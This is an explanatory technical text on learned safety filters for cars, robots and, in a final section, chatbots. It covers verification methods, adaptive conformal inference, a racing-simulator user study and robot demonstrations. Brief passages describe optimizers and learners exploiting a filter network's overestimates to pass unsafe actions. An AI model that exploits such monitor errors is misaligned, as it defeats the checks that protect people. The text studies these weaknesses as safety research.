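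A single linear boundary also cannot describe every set of safe actions. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering hard left or hard right may be safe while driving straight is not, but a linear boundary that excludes driving straight must also exclude one of the safe turns.

### What one error can cost

The original guarantee requires V to be right everywhere on the boundary of the safe set, so it does not extend to a network, which can be accurate on average but badly wrong in one place. If the network's value for the car's second burst of acceleration is a metre too high, the wrapper computes +0.14 m instead of −0.86 m and allows the action. The car then hits the wall at 2.9 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next moment on.

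Optimization can exploit such errors. The racing wrapper had to find the safe command closest to the driver's. When it searched the whole range of commands with the learned Q, its safety record was unsatisfactory, probably because such a search favours commands that the network overrates. Lidard and colleagues got much better results by trying only 2,000 blends of the driver's command and the fallback controller's. A learner can also exploit these errors, because training will teach it to repeat an overrated action that earns a high reward.

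### Simulating the fallback before accepting an action

A wrapper doesn't have to trust a learned fallback controller if it simulates each recovery before relying on it. Bastani's wrapper does this with its learned recovery policies. If the model is exact and the simulated path ends in a terminal set, the action is safe even if the fallback controller has learned badly.

A single simulation tests the fallback against only one sequence of disturbances. Some wrappers simulate the fallback against a learned adversary, which shows only that the machine survives that adversary. A stronger check computes a region containing every state the machine could reach under any disturbance within the bound, and accepts the action only if the whole region avoids failure and ends in the terminal set. This restores a robust guarantee, but the region usually grows with every step, so the check can reject a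 long fallback that would have worked.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues tried two learned wrappers in Safety Gymnasium, and only the one that simulated its fallback avoided all violations while the task policy trained. However, a camera-based robot may have no simulator except another network that predicts what the camera will record, and the proof then depends on how accurate that network is.

### Testing a random sample of states

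Statistical verification measures how often the network's errors make the fallback fail. The computer draws random states from the learned safe set, simulates the learned fallback from each and counts the failures. If 3,000 states produce none, the fallback fails, with 95 percent confidence, from at most 0.1 percent of the states in the set. If some runs fail, the designer can shrink the set, for instance from V ≥ 0 to V ≥ 0.5, and test again with new samples.

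Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin. Suppose the computer compares the network's estimate with the simulated outcome in 99 random states and sorts the errors (estimate minus outcome) from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 0.4 m, the wrapper subtracts 0.4 m from every estimate. For a new state drawn in the same way, there is then at least a 95 percent probability that the corrected estimate is no higher than the outcome. This holds however the network was built. *CrossSafe* (2026) cites five works that bound the errors of learned wrappers with conformal prediction.

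Both proofs concern states drawn at random, which is not how a learner chooses them. If 0.1 percent of the set is dangerous and the fastest line through a bend crosses that part, the learner may drive through it on every lap.

### Adjusting the margin while the machine runs

Successive states of a moving machine depend on one another, which also breaks the assumption behind ordinary conformal prediction. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore use a version that adjusts to errors as they occur. Their wrapper repeats four steps:

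1. It takes the network's Q for the learner's action and subtracts a margin q. If the result is too low, the fallback controller acts.
2. After the action, it applies the discounted update to the new state. The amount by which the first estimate was too high is the error for that step.
3. It counts a miss if the error was larger than q.
4. It sets the next q so that a share 1 − α_t of all past errors lies below it, after adjusting α_t.

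The adjustment is

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where α is the long-run share of misses the designer will accept, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the wrapper more cautious, and any other step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. After a run of misses, q becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

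By the theorem behind the method, the actual share of misses after T steps differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT). If α₁ is also 0.2, the bound is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. It holds even if the network is inaccurate or the machine's behaviour changes.

Not every miss leads to a crash, however, and a crash can become unavoidable before the wrapper records a miss. The wrapper checks each estimate against the same network's value for the next state. If the network rates the car as safe at 9 m and in the states that follow, the wrapper records no miss until the measured distance is small, and by then the car cannot stop in time. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft for this reason, and they do not assume that the fallback is safe.

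The method was tested on two simulated cars that navigated by images. The table gives the average number of steps in each run when the network rated the car's state as unsafe.

| Test | No wrapper | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, as in training (about 600 steps) | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Simple car, disturbed speed and steering (about 600 steps) | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
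| Safety Gymnasium car (1,000 steps) | 287 | 140 | 36 |

These are the network's own ratings, not counts of collisions, so they are only indirect evidence of safety. The wrappers also interfered severely in the harder test. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a wrapper and 1.2 with either one, and the fallback was in control more than 40 percent of the time.

### A learned wrapper for racing drivers

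A study by Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested learned wrappers with human drivers. The 83 participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a GT3 car around the Silverstone circuit in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in one of three groups, and five more minutes without help. All knew they might receive assistance in the middle session, but not which kind.

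- 29 drivers had a last-moment wrapper, which handed control to the learned fallback at the edge of the safe set.
- 29 had a smooth wrapper, which made the smallest change that satisfied Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 V(x). The margin could thus shrink by at most 30 percent per step, at 30 steps a second.
- 25 had no wrapper.

Both wrappers used the same learned Q and fallback, so the comparison isolates the effect of how they intervened. Training took more than three weeks because the simulator ran only in real time. To avoid wasting that time on easy driving, the training program first accelerated the car and then often steered it into danger before the fallback began to practise.

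Drivers using the smooth wrapper had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not significant, nor was the difference in failures between the two wrappers.

The wrappers differed more clearly in how they interfered. The smooth one intervened more often, for 30.3 percent of the driving time compared with 19.7 percent for the last-moment one, but it changed the driver's commands less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305. Drivers with the smooth wrapper reported more control, a smoother ride and greater satisfaction. So the size of the changes mattered more to these drivers than their frequency. Drivers with the smooth wrapper were also more satisfied than unassisted drivers, and their sense of control was not significantly lower.

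Lap times did not differ significantly. Both assisted groups were slower in the last session than in the middle one, whereas unassisted drivers kept improving. This may mean people relied on the wrapper instead of learning to brake, though the difference was too small to be sure.

The study is strong evidence about how people experience interventions, but weaker evidence about whether the wrapper meets the high-confidence requirement. The 29 drivers with the smooth wrapper drove for 290 minutes in total, so even if they had no failures, the result would be compatible with one failure every 97 minutes on average. They also drove on the track the wrapper had trained on, in ideal weather and without tyre wear.

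### Learned wrappers on real robots

Learned wrappers already run on legged robots. In *MAGICS* (2024), a person tugged at a Go2 robot with forces that peaked above 120 newtons, and the wrapper kept it on its feet throughout the 25-second test.

*Winning a Won Game* gave the same kind of robot a harder task, jumping across a 25 cm gap. A wrapper that only avoids falls can succeed by never jumping, so the new wrapper also protects the robot's ability to reach the far side, land and stay safe there. The policy inside it could only walk towards the far side, so the crouch and the jump came from the wrapper. The real robot made the jump and landed safely. In simulation, a learned adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons of force, and each wrapper had 1,000 attempts.

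| What the wrapper protects | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Avoiding failure and reaching the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Also staying safe after landing | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

With exact values, the last wrapper would never fail from a state where success is possible. It failed in 13 percent of attempts, so either the networks' estimates were wrong or some attempts began in states where success was impossible. It is also harder to call the intervention minimal in this task, because a wrapper that performs the jump does much of what the learner was supposed to do.

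The wrapper in *FAITH* ran on a G1 humanoid. A laser scanner measured the surroundings ten times a second, and the wrapper used the nearest point in each of 64 directions. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes around it. When the network finds no safe action, for example during a fall that the wrapper can no longer prevent, the wrapper chooses an action that should keep the worst harm low. The paper gave no failure counts for these demonstrations and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delays.

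### Could a wrapper protect a conversation?

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes wrappers for chatbots and other AI systems that interact with people. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help with heating food. If the chatbot answers "put it in a bowl", the child may choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. Like the car's second burst of acceleration, the answer is harmless in itself but can lead to harm later. A wrapper would change the answer to "put it in a microwave-safe bowl".

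The parts of a wrapper carry over as follows:

| Part of the wrapper | For the car | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | distance and speed | the network's encoding of the conversation, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the state of the world |
| Action | accelerating or braking | the next word or sentence, or an online operation |
| Disturbance | a wet road | what the person writes or does |
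| Failure set | the car is past the wall's surface | a critical human need is violated, for instance by injury or ruinous financial loss |

Bajcsy and Fisac separate needs from values. Values, such as a preference for friendly answers, belong in the objective that the AI system maximizes, while needs are limits that it must never break. A filter that checks each answer for offensive content is like a safety wrapper for a car that looks only one step ahead. Bajcsy and Fisac's wrapper would have to predict how the person might respond over many turns and supply a safer answer, not just detect a bad one.

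Each part is harder to define than it is for a car. Nobody can measure a person's beliefs, list every need in advance or give a formula for the distance to a violation. The range of human responses serves as the disturbance bound and creates the same conflict. If the designer accounts for everything a person could conceivably do, the wrapper may block almost every useful answer.

The proposal is a roadmap for a wrapper that has not been tested as a whole, though researchers have tested some of its parts on robots. Huriot and colleagues simulated cars whose wrappers worked on a network's encoding of images instead of physical variables. *CrossSafe* mentions wrappers that enforce safety rules given in words. The test that Chittepu and colleagues ran on language models bounds a model's average harmfulness but does not correct individual answers.

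The repairs for learned wrappers would also face new difficulties. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to simulate people, so that a wrapper could test an answer before giving it, but the test would only be as accurate as the simulation. Adaptive conformal inference requires the result of each action, and a chatbot may never be told which bowl the child used.
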